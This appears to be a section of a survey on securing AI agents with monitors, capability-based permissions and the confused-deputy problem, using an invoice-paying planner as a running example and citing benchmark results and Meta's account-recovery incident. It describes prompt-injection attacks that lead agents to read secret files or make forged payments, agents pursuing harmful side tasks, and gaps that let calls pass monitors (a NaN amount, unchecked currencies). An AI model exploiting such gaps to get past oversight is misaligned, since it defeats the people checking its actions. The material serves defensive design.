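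Nguyen's *VerAct* compares language models with symbolic rules as checkers of proposed actions, using planning tasks with safety limits such as maximum medicine doses and spending thresholds. Performance fell by 41% when language models verified the actions, which Nguyen attributes mainly to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). The VerAct system instead lets a model propose actions and checks them with symbolic rules. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, it completed 80.1% of the tasks and never broke a constraint. Guardrails based on code generation achieved only 15.4%. Limits on doses and spending suit symbolic rules unusually well, because a designer can write them as exact conditions.

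Sistla and colleagues tested less tidy cases, using recordings of agents doing software work. Some of the agents also pursued a harmful side task. The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. They ran Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy included in its instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
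|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. Even when given the policy, it allowed some requests to addresses that the policy did not permit. But the comparison favours Tether. It includes only runs in which Tether could model every action, and Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. Auto Mode also received only the text of each command, so it missed attacks inside scripts, while Tether tracked what the scripts did. Part of the gap therefore comes from the information each monitor had rather than from its method of reaching a verdict.

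Rules also cannot judge content, and better engineering will not change that. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone or something to make such a judgment. For example, an agent might insert malicious code into a file that it has permission to edit, and a rule about files and network addresses cannot distinguish that edit from a useful one.

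Hempel and colleagues combine the two methods. A written policy decides most cases, and a language model or a person decides only those the policy leaves open. Meanwhile, the monitor holds back the effects, so the model or person can see what the agent does next before deciding. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, this reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as without a monitor. When the monitor instead refused every open case, about as few attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks.

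In that test, the model contributed by letting legitimate work through. If an attacker persuades it to approve something harmful, the damage is limited to cases that the policy left open, because the model cannot overrule a refusal. The 2.7% figure applies to a steered planner, not a misaligned one. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise where its data came from. If it does, they guarantee only that every effect must pass the monitor, which may approve the wrong ones.

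### What agent frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph (counted as one framework), LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic was looking for code that checks the actual values in a tool call against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the check fails.

All three limit tool exposure, meaning which tools the model can call at all. None of them, by default, performs per-call authorisation, meaning a check on whether this particular call, with these values, is allowed. (The "capability gates" of Mellafe Zuvic's title are limits on tool exposure, and have nothing to do with unforgeable references.)

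LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the format of the arguments, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. With Stripe's toolkit, a developer can restrict which actions are available and what the access key permits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. A format check can confirm that an account number is text, but not that it belongs to the right supplier.

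These findings concern default settings. Developers can add their own checks, and LangChain offers an optional step that waits for a person's approval. Mellafe Zuvic also had no access to the code on Stripe's servers, which may perform further checks. Some developers have noticed the problem. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had abandoned their framework's authorisation features and written their own.

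Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about a partly different group. They found no built-in authorisation in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, and partial protection in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. They ran LangGraph but only read the code or specification for the others. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system. Both work for VotalAI, a company that sells a product to fill this gap.

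Lazer and colleagues tested agents without such a check. They asked the agents to summarise a report in which they had planted an instruction to read a secret file. In all four frameworks, the agents used their file-reading tool to open it. In another experiment, a planner without powers of its own wrote instructions for an executor that could run shell commands, with no monitor between them. When a maintenance request asked for a remote connection that would have given an outsider control of the machine, the planner wrote the command and sent it to the executor. Only a filter that recognised this type of command stopped it from running. Every experiment used the same small model, gpt-4o-mini, so a stronger model might have refused more often.

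Mellafe Zuvic's separate test of 27 models suggests how much the choice of model matters. Its planted instructions presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. On average, the 15 leading models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. Firms are likely to choose cheaper models for high-volume work such as invoices.

### ScopeGate and the wrong account number

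Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a monitor in ordinary code that applies five checks to every tool call. Suppose the stationery supplier's €340 bill arrives with a forged note about new bank details, and the planner proposes paying the account in the note.

1. **Scope:** ScopeGate looks for the tool in the policy. The policy covers payments, so the proposal passes. An unknown or misspelt tool name would fail here.
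2. **Authorisation:** ScopeGate looks for the account number on the list of verified accounts. It is missing, so ScopeGate refuses the payment and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling:** If the account had been correct, ScopeGate would have checked that the amount was an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling. With a ceiling of €500, the €340 would have passed.
4. **Idempotency:** The payment would also have needed a key, a reference that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The key has to come from trusted software, not from the model.
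5. **Default deny:** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass all the other checks, and treats any error during checking as a refusal.

The money check shows why refusal is the safer default. An early version of ScopeGate checked whether the amount was above the ceiling. A payment of NaN ("not a number", the value computers use for the result of an invalid calculation) passed because NaN is not greater than any number. Mellafe Zuvic's tests exposed the flaw, and the current version requires the amount to lie within the permitted range, so it rejects NaN.

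To test the whole arrangement, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call to redirect a merchant's income to an attacker's account. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. With ScopeGate in place, the same call failed the authorisation check and nothing changed.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of attacks, which included altered account numbers, misspelt tool names and strange amounts. In a further test, another model spent 40 rounds trying to get an unauthorised call past ScopeGate, and received the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 legitimate ones. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls and allowed the 2 legitimate ones. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

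One person wrote the monitor, the attacks and the audit, and every payment was simulated. Zero successes in 29 attempts is also weak statistical evidence by itself, because a true success rate of nearly 10% could produce that result even if the attempts were independent. The code is a better reason for confidence. It is short and compares an account number with a fixed list, so a reader can see why a number that isn't on the list fails. Neither test measured what an attacker could do with an account on the list.

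### What a perfect monitor lets through

Anderson warned that the reference monitor is "not a model of secure computing". It keeps programs within limits, but someone has to decide what those limits should be. *Agenra* makes the same point about AI agents. The monitor cannot enforce a rule that the task needs if that rule is missing from the policy.

Refusing by default solves only part of this problem. ScopeGate blocks a tool that the overseer forgets to list, but if the overseer lists the tool and forgets to restrict one of its arguments, ScopeGate accepts any value for that argument. Suppose the invoice firm's payment tool lets the planner choose a currency, and the policy restricts only the account and the amount. A payment of 500 Kuwaiti dinars would pass the money check because 500 is within the ceiling, although the payment is worth well over €1,000.

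An overbroad grant causes the same trouble even when no rule is missing. The €480 payment for goods that never arrived passes all five of ScopeGate's checks. A second such payment also passes, because ScopeGate evaluates each call separately. Monitors such as Agenra can keep a running count, but no monitor that watches one run at a time can detect every kind of harm.

Anderson's monitor checked whether a user was allowed to read or change a file, which an administrator could record in advance, but nobody can record in advance whether a supplier will deliver. Unless the overseer gives the monitor a trustworthy record of deliveries and a rule that uses it, the monitor will approve the €480 payment even if it meets all three of Anderson's requirements.

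## Capabilities that name a thing and grant its use

ScopeGate starts from a tool that can pay anyone and relies on rules to narrow it, so if the overseer forgets to write a limit, the tool can make payments it shouldn't. In an object-capability system, a program starts with no powers and someone has to grant it each one. If the overseer forgets one, the program can do less than it should.

### A reference that carries its own permission

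On most computers, anyone can name a file, and the operating system separately decides whether they may open it. In the object-capability model, a program can act on a thing only if it holds a reference to it. The reference both identifies the thing and grants the right to use it, and no program can forge one.

Miller and Shapiro trace the model to a 1966 article by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. In that design, each computation had a list of capabilities and could act only on the things in its list. A computation could also start another and grant it items from the list, optionally with fewer rights, such as the right to run some code but not to read it.

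Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the only four ways in which one program, Bob, can come to hold a reference to another, Carol:

- **Initial conditions:** Bob already held the reference when the system started.
- **Parenthood:** Bob created Carol.
- **Endowment:** Alice, who held a reference to Carol, created Bob and gave him the reference as she did so.
- **Introduction:** Alice, who holds references to both Bob and Carol, sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol.

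Miller sums up these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of programs, nothing either group does can connect them. An overseer can therefore rule out some effects just by checking which programs hold which references.

Plain data, such as numbers and text, gives only information and no access to anything.

### Copying a file in two ways

Miller and Shapiro show what this changes by comparing two Unix commands that copy a file. A user who types `cp foo.txt bar.txt` sends `cp` two pieces of text. `cp` has to find and open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name, which means all the user's files.

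When a user runs `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` needs only the right to read the first and write to the second, and it never receives their names.

Unix runs both programs with all of the user's authority, but the comparison is about the least authority each one needs. An administrator could remove almost all of `cat`'s authority and it would still copy the file, but doing the same to `cp` would break it.

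The invoice planner's payment tool works like `cp`. The planner sends it a supplier's name and an amount, and the software behind the tool must be able to pay any supplier the planner might name.

### Narrowing the invoice grant

Suppose the overseer replaces the payment tool with a capability to pay the stationery supplier's €340 bill. The planner no longer supplies a payee, an account number or an amount, because the capability already fixes all three. A forged note about new bank details can't change any of these, so the overseer doesn't need a check to catch it.

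The table compares this capability with broader powers, assuming that the firm's account holds €200,000.

| What the planner holds | Possible payees | Possible amounts per payment | Most it can pay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general payment tool | Anyone | 20,000,000 | €200,000 |
| The original grant | 40 | 50,000 | €200,000 |
| A capability to pay the stationer up to €500 at a time | 1 | 50,000 | €200,000 |
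| The same capability, usable once | 1 | 50,000 | €500 |
| A capability to pay the stationer's €340 bill once | 1 | 1 | €340 |

Limiting the payees and the size of each payment doesn't cap the total, because 400 payments of €500 would still empty the account. To cap the total, the overseer must also limit the number of uses. If the firm issues one single-use capability for each of the month's 60 bills, and no bill exceeds €500, the planner can pay out at most €30,000. It can still pay bills late or leave them unpaid.

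A capability to pay one bill is a useful safeguard only if the process that creates it checks that the firm owes the money. If a program creates one for every PDF in the invoice folder, a €480 bill for goods that never arrived will get its own capability. The firm can prevent this by having the purchasing system create capabilities from orders and delivery notes instead. Somebody still has to judge what the firm owes, but they can do so before the planner is involved.

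Attenuation limits the authority the planner passes on. If the planner holds the €500 capability for the stationer and uses a second AI model to handle stationery bills, it can give this helper a copy that pays at most €340 and works once. The copy is a small program that holds the original capability and forwards only the requests that fit the limits. The planner's own authority stays the same, but a helper that reads a hostile document can lose at most €340.

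The overseer can later withdraw a power if it gives the planner a forwarder, like the one Alice lent to Bob, instead of the capability itself. Switching off the forwarder also cuts off the helper, because the planner could pass on only the forwarder. A simple forwarder fails if the service behind it returns a direct reference to itself, which the planner could then use without the forwarder. Miller describes a stronger version, a membrane, that wraps every reference passing through it in either direction and disables them all together.

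Revocation is less reliable between machines because the message that switches off a forwarder may never arrive, leaving access in place. Miller proposes a dead man's switch, a forwarder that disables itself when it loses contact with its owner. An expiry time gives similar protection without any message. If the capability for the €340 bill expires after an hour, the planner cannot use it the next day, even if a hostile document misleads the planner.

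### How capabilities differ from access lists

Most systems control access by keeping a list, for each file or account, of the users who may use it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro dispute three beliefs that many researchers held about capabilities: that they are the same information as these lists in another form, that they cannot be contained, and that they cannot be withdrawn.

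Access-list systems and capability systems differ in how permissions change. The belief that they are equivalent comes from a table that shows permissions at one moment, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list is a column of this table and a list of capabilities is a row, so the two seem to hold the same facts.

Capabilities and access lists also point in opposite directions. A capability points from a program to a resource, so it can serve as the resource's name. An access list points from the resource to its users, so a program needs a separate way to name the resource, such as a file name. The list also needs names for its users. Because programs start and stop constantly, administrators list people or accounts instead of programs, and every program a person runs gets all of that person's rights. The bank's access list, for example, has an entry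 for the executor that covers every payment it makes, whatever the reason.

The belief that capabilities cannot be contained comes in large part from an argument Boebert published in 1984. Suppose Bob may read secret files and Alice may not. Alice holds a capability to write to a public area of memory, and she stores a copy of it there. Bob may read public memory, so he picks up the copy and can now write secrets where Alice can read them.

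Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works on a system that stores capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so Bob's permission to read data from memory does not let him take capabilities out of it. The rule of introduction also prevents Alice from passing Bob anything unless she already holds a reference to him.

As for revocation, Miller and colleagues point to the forwarder, which leaves the program holding its capability but makes that capability useless.

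They also concede that capabilities cannot be contained or withdrawn if, like keys, anyone can copy them and give them away. Their argument that such keys are not true capabilities is partly about the meaning of the word, but they also cite a long list of systems that used protected references. The concession matters for AI agents because a secret or signed token that a program can read and copy behaves like a key unless something else restricts who may use it.

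### When the planner only writes text

A proposal is text, and therefore data, so it cannot carry a capability. This helps with containment because a planner cannot leak a capability it never holds. But the executor has to turn the names in the proposal back into references, and it uses its own powers to do so. If the planner writes "pay the stationer €340", the executor supplies the right to make the payment the planner named, just as `cp` uses its own permissions to open the files named in a command. This can turn the executor into a confused deputy.

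A capability can be written into text as a secret number. Miller describes a network protocol that gives each object a random number too long to guess and lets anyone who knows the number use the object. The planner could then use the same digits to name a payment and to prove its right to make it. But if the planner put those digits in an email to the auditor, anyone who read the email could use them too. Miller accepts that between machines that do not trust each other, nothing can stop a data channel from carrying such permissions.

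*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) avoids this with opaque handles, which are random reference IDs that work only under recorded conditions. When the planner reads an invoice, a trusted gateway stores the document and returns an ID, such as INV_42. The gateway records who may use the ID, in which session, until when, and which outside destinations the executor may send the content to. The planner can include INV_42 in a proposal, but only the executor can exchange it for the document, so an outsider who obtained the ID from an email could not use it.

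The handle restores the link between naming and authority only for the document. In Ma and Schmid's example, the planner proposes to send INV_42 to approver@corp.com. The address is ordinary text, so a policy still has to check it. An overseer could also issue handles for recipients, which would limit the planner to those people, but the planner could still choose the wrong one. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action their policy allows is what the user wanted.

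Handles also hide information the planner may need. A planner given only INV_42 cannot tell whether the bill is for €340 or €34,000, so the gateway adds a short summary with the supplier, the amount and the due date. The summary keeps at most eight fields per container and cuts text fields at 512 characters. By design, each summary reveals some of the information the handle was meant to protect.

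On AgentDojo, with the small model gpt-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%. These figures measure the whole system, including its policy checks, so they do not show how much the handles contributed.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, is stricter. Untrusted data reaches the protected model only as handles. Whenever the model passes a handle to a tool, a confirmation step first displays the actual content. For the invoice firm, that could mean 60 confirmations a month, or one that displays all 60 items.

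### Names that a compiler checks

Another approach lets the planner write short programs that can use only the names the overseer has defined. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present TACIT, a system in which an agent writes code in a restricted form of Scala. Before the code runs, a compiler checks which capabilities each part uses.

In the main example, an agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The overseer defines an environment containing a document database and one output file. The agent can refer to both by name, and the compiler rejects any code that uses a capability the agent was not given.

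The planner still produces only text, but the names in it refer to things in a small environment that the overseer built, not to everything the executor can reach. This is closer to `cat` than to `cp`. For the stationery bill, that environment might contain a single item, `stationeryBill`, with a single operation, `pay`. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same idea to code that a model generates in the middle of a larger program. The generated code can use only the capabilities already available at that point.

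TACIT can also give the agent access to a folder for the length of one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access for later. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in agents' task performance. The guarantees depend on the compiler, which uses an experimental feature of Scala, and on the library that connects the code to real files and networks. Someone also has to write a suitable environment for each kind of request.

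### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

Suppose a bill mentions a credit note in a folder the planner has no capability for. The planner cannot open the folder, and if its grant is narrow enough, it cannot refer to the folder either.

Miller recognised that the least authority a program needs changes as it runs, and recommended granting authority "just-in-time, not excess authority just-in-case". The thesis describes Polaris, a system for Windows in which selecting a spreadsheet in the usual way also gives Excel access to that one file. This takes no extra effort, because the user had to choose the file anyway.

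A planner that works through invoices overnight has no one present to make such choices. It has to request the credit note in text, and someone or something has to decide whether to turn that text into a capability. The name still has to be interpreted, but when the capability is granted instead of when the planner acts. The overseer can avoid the delay by granting every folder at the start, but that gives up most of the benefit.

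In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) try to automate the decision. A language model drafts short-lived permissions from the user's request and the other material in the agent's context, and ordinary code checks each draft before any action takes effect. They argue that a user's request and the text of a document should not have equal power to choose a destination or widen access. The design conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of a policy should come from a model's output. Its safety therefore depends on how well the code can reject unsafe permissions when the model has read hostile text.

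### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, present a system that issues a capability for each tool call. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine made of ordinary code then checks seven conditions:

1. AgentCap has not suspended the agent.
2. The tool is in the catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments, such as a payee, have support from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows the declared purpose.
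5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
7. The call would not give the agent a forbidden combination of powers.

If all seven hold, the engine issues a signed token for that agent, session, action and resource. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once.

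Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection tests.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
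| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

AgentCap reduced the task completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no attack. Each result comes from a single run. Both test sets date from 2024, so nobody designed their attacks to defeat AgentCap.

A comparison with an earlier system, Progent, gives some idea of how many fewer tasks agents complete when the policy writer does not know the tasks in advance. In Progent, the model writes a policy for each task as it arrives. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.04% of the AgentDojo tasks under Progent and 78.35% under AgentCap. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because the model had not anticipated the values they would contain. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's AgentDojo policies themselves after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks, so an overseer who cannot read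 the tasks beforehand might do worse.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o targeted only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot protect. Others used arguments that the policy left unprotected, or arrived through fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. The sample payment grant has a similar gap because it protects the payee but not the amount.

The trust score could also let an attacker delay a firm's payments by provoking a single refused call. A refusal cuts the score by 30%, and a normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. An agent that starts at the default of 0.8 would drop to 0.56 after one refusal. The sample payment grant requires 0.8, so with these settings the agent would need 79 normal calls before it could pay anyone again.

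AgentCap's tokens are also broader than a capability to pay one bill. The sample token covers transfers from the account in general, and the payee is still passed as text for the policy engine to check. Each token works once, but the sample grant doesn't limit how many the agent may request.

Agents can pass tokens on to other agents, but only in a weaker form. If a parent token has action a, resource r, budget b, expiry time e and remaining delegation depth d, the child's token must satisfy:

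a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

A child token can allow fewer uses and less time than its parent, and AgentCap can also restrict the sequence of its calls. But the child must cover the same resource, so an agent with a token for transfers in general cannot give its helper one that allows payments only to the stationer.

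## The confused deputy

An executor that acts on a name in a proposal uses its own powers on whatever the planner has named. Norm Hardy described how this can go wrong in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he called a "nearly true story". The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers.

### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. It was stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write optional debugging output to.

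The staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, which held the billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler requested to open BILL for writing, the operating system opened it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

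The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first. It became unsafe when the staff granted the licence, although nobody had changed the code. To notice the danger, the staff would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

The obvious repairs fail. The compiler cannot refuse all files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It also cannot refuse all files in SYSX, because some people may have legitimate access to that directory. A rule against BILL alone would protect only that file, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added.

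Tymshare instead added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler specify whether it was using its own licence or the customer's authority. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the method did not extend easily to powers other than file access. The rules for opening a file were already hard to manage, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, while programs that had worked broke whenever a restriction was added.

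Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was supposed to write statistics under its own licence and debugging output under the customer's authority, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to each file. It gave the operating system only a file name, and the operating system accepted the request if either authority covered it.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT for writing statistics, and the customer would pass it a reference to the file for debugging output. The compiler would never need a file name. A customer without access to BILL would have no reference to BILL to pass. This also protects STAT, which a rule protecting only BILL would leave exposed.

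### What makes a deputy vulnerable

Three conditions made the attack possible:

1. The deputy could do something that the requester could not.
2. The requester could choose what the deputy acted on.
3. The system checked the deputy's rights to that thing and never the requester's.

In the mailing-list discussion *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) gives a shorter definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else." Access lists allow this because they keep names separate from rights. Miller and colleagues call the opposite property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

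Some newer systems use signed certificates as capabilities but bring the problem back by letting programs select them by name. In *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities* (Karp, 2026), Bob has one certificate to query a resource and another to update it. He calls a service that queries its first argument and updates its second. Both arguments have the same name, so Bob cannot say which certificate goes with which argument. If the software pairs them wrongly, the call fails, which is an inconvenience rather than a breach. Karp calls this a corner case, but Bob, like the compiler, holds two authorities and cannot say which one he means. Matt Rice adds in the same discussion that Bob might use the service hundreds of times before he meets the problem.

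The word "confused" is misleading. Mark Miller, replying in Karp's discussion, notes that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". The compiler wrote to the file it was told to use, and nobody deceived it. A language model can be deceived, but a system built around one can have a confused deputy even if the model understands everything correctly.

### When the planner is the deputy, and when the executor is

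In an AI system, "confused deputy" can describe two failures. An outsider can use the planner as a deputy, or the planner can use the executor as one.

Suppose the stationery supplier is owed €340 and hides a line in its PDF saying that another €480 is overdue. The supplier cannot submit proposals to the firm's monitor, but the planner can, and it proposes the extra payment after reading the line. The monitor allows the payment because the supplier is on the list and the amount is below €500. The planner is the deputy here, because it used its authority on behalf of a supplier that had none. The monitor checked only whether the planner was allowed to propose the payment.

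Suppose the payment tool also saves a receipt under a file name the planner chooses. The executor stores receipts in the same folder as the list of verified suppliers, and it can write to any file there. The planner proposes the genuine €340 payment but gives the supplier list's file name for the receipt. The monitor checks only the payee and the amount, so it approves the proposal. The executor pays the supplier and then overwrites the list with the receipt. The monitor can no longer find any supplier and refuses every later payment.

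In this case the executor is the deputy. The planner had no right to change the list, just as Tymshare's customer had no right to change BILL.

The two failures need different repairs. The firm can protect the list by writing receipts to a fixed location, or by checking the file name against the planner's grant instead of the executor's rights. Neither change would stop the €480 payment, because the grant allows the planner to propose it. The firm could stop the payment by keeping the supplier's text away from the planner or by requiring a delivery record before each payment. A filter that removed every hostile instruction from the invoices would also stop the payment, but a misaligned planner could still overwrite the list.

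An attacker can also combine the two. The supplier can reach the executor through the planner if the hidden line tells the planner which file name to use for the receipt. Even then, sending all receipts to a fixed location would protect the list.

### Meta's account-recovery tool

A failure at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows how much damage an executor-side error can do. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that its AI support assistant could carry out a growing set of requests, including password resets. The company had also begun offering the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in.

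The tool that failed, High Touch Support, was an AI-assisted system that people locked out of Instagram could ask to email them a password-reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not properly check whether the address a person gave matched the one on the account, so it sent strangers reset links for other people's accounts. A stranger could then log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

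The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times report based partly on internal documents, says the attack affected about 34,000 accounts. The attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. One of the hijacked accounts was the White House account from Barack Obama's presidency, dormant since 2017. The number of actual victims may be lower. Meta describes its count for Nebraska, 37 users, as an upper bound because some owners may have accessed their own accounts.

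All three conditions for a confused deputy were present. Meta's system could send a reset link for any account, and the strangers could not. The strangers chose both the account and the address, and the system did not check whether they had a right to that account. Nobody had to hide instructions in a document or trick a model into ignoring its rules. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) judged that the case hardly counted as prompt injection.

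Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Isaac and Tan that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. This is a reasonable view of where the check belonged, since ordinary code can compare two email addresses more reliably than a language model can. But the compiler at Tymshare also functioned as intended, and Meta's tool was dangerous because it took requests from people who could not log in and passed them to a service that would accept any address.

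A narrower tool would take only an account name and send the link to the address already on file. A stranger could then trigger an unwanted email but could not receive the link. This would not help users who had also lost access to their email, so Meta would need another way to verify their identity. Meta also had reason to automate recovery. It says its AI agents increased the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year.

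Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the attack. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching.

### A formal definition

In their 2016 paper *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. They use a small programming language in which each block of code runs with one party's authority. Every memory location has an owner, and a block can write to a location only if the block's party ranks at least as high as the owner. The attacker can fill one block with any code and wants to change the values in certain locations.

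Let v(r, c) be the final value in location r after the attacker runs code c. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every c and every r in the attacker's set, at least one of these statements is true:

- **No control:** v(r, c′) = v(r, c) for any other code c′ that the attacker could have run.
- **Direct write:** Some code c″, run alone with the attacker's own authority, would leave the value v(r, c) in r.

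An attack exists only when the attacker influences a value through the program that the attacker could not have written alone, since otherwise it would not need a deputy. Tymshare's customer did this to BILL, and the invoice planner did it to the supplier list.

The definition resembles information-flow integrity, an older standard which requires that untrusted data in memory at the start have no effect on trusted data at the end. Rajani and colleagues prove that every program with this kind of integrity is free from confused-deputy attacks, but a program can be free from these attacks without having integrity. For example, a program that copies an untrusted value into a trusted location violates integrity, because a different starting value would produce a different result. If the program contains no block for the attacker to fill, it still has no confused deputy, because no attacker ever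 acts.

### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Rajani and colleagues then compare two ways of running programs in their language. Under access control, the system checks a block's rights when it tries to write. Under capabilities, a block can never obtain a write reference to a location it may not change. The attack on the compiler succeeds under access control but fails under capabilities, as Hardy argued.

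But capabilities do not stop every attack. In a simplified notation, one of the paper's examples is a single line of privileged code:

`if a then h := 41 else h := 42`

The attacker can write to a but not to h. Setting a to true makes h 41, and setting it to false makes h 42, so the attacker controls h indirectly. Capabilities cannot prevent this because the attacker never passes a reference to h. The privileged code already has one, and the attacker only influences how that code uses it.

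Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation. In explicit designation, the attacker supplies the reference itself, as the customer did with BILL. In another of their examples, a program takes a value the attacker wrote and copies it into a protected location, much as a web server might pass hostile text to a database.

The distinction helps explain why the two failures in the invoice system need different repairs. In the first, the planner designated the supplier list by giving the executor its file name, so a capability for the receipt's destination would solve the problem. In the second, the supplier's hidden line influenced how the planner used a power it already had. If the planner held only a capability to pay that supplier up to €500, the supplier's text could still influence the amount. If it held only a single-use capability for the €340 bill, the text could influence only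 whether and when the planner paid.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* states that designation and authorisation "must be combined" to rule out confused deputies. Combining them would have protected BILL but would not protect h.

Capabilities do prevent every attack under two strong restrictions. Privileged code must contain no references that allow writing to the protected locations the attacker wants to change, and memory must contain none when the program starts. The code can then never obtain one, so nothing can change those locations. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. An executor that met them would have no access to the firm's bank account.

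Ten years later, Karp asked whether anyone had proved that confused deputies were impossible in capability systems. William Leslie replied that a programmer can easily create one by storing a deputy's capabilities in a table and letting the client choose among them. The invoice executor works this way when it turns a supplier's name into a payment. This is safe only if the planner is allowed to use every entry in the table.

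Miller thinks a deputy that designates things only by capabilities is not vulnerable to the attack. Many normal deputies do not meet this condition, and he thinks most of them are safe anyway, although this argument cannot prove it. In practice he uses a looser rule that a deputy is probably safe if it does not perform rights amplification, which means combining something from the client with something of its own to gain a power that neither provides separately. An executor that exchanges a SecureClaw handle such as INV_42 for the stored document does something similar, so designers should examine that step closely.

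Miller's rule is less helpful when the deputy is a language model. A planner that pays €480 because of a hidden line in an invoice has not amplified any rights, since it could already propose that payment.

### Tracking where values come from

Rajani and colleagues also study provenance tracking, which works with ordinary access control and needs no capabilities. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and stops privileged code from writing the value to a protected location if that source is less trusted than the location's owner.

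A simple version tracks only values that the program reads and copies. It catches a hostile value copied into a protected location but misses the attack on h, because 41 and 42 come from the trusted program. It relaxes the restriction on what memory may initially contain, but still forbids privileged code from containing the dangerous references.

The full version also tracks what influenced the program's decisions. When the program tests a, every write inside that branch inherits a's label, so the system blocks the write to h.

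| Attack | Access control | Capabilities | Simple provenance tracking | Full provenance tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
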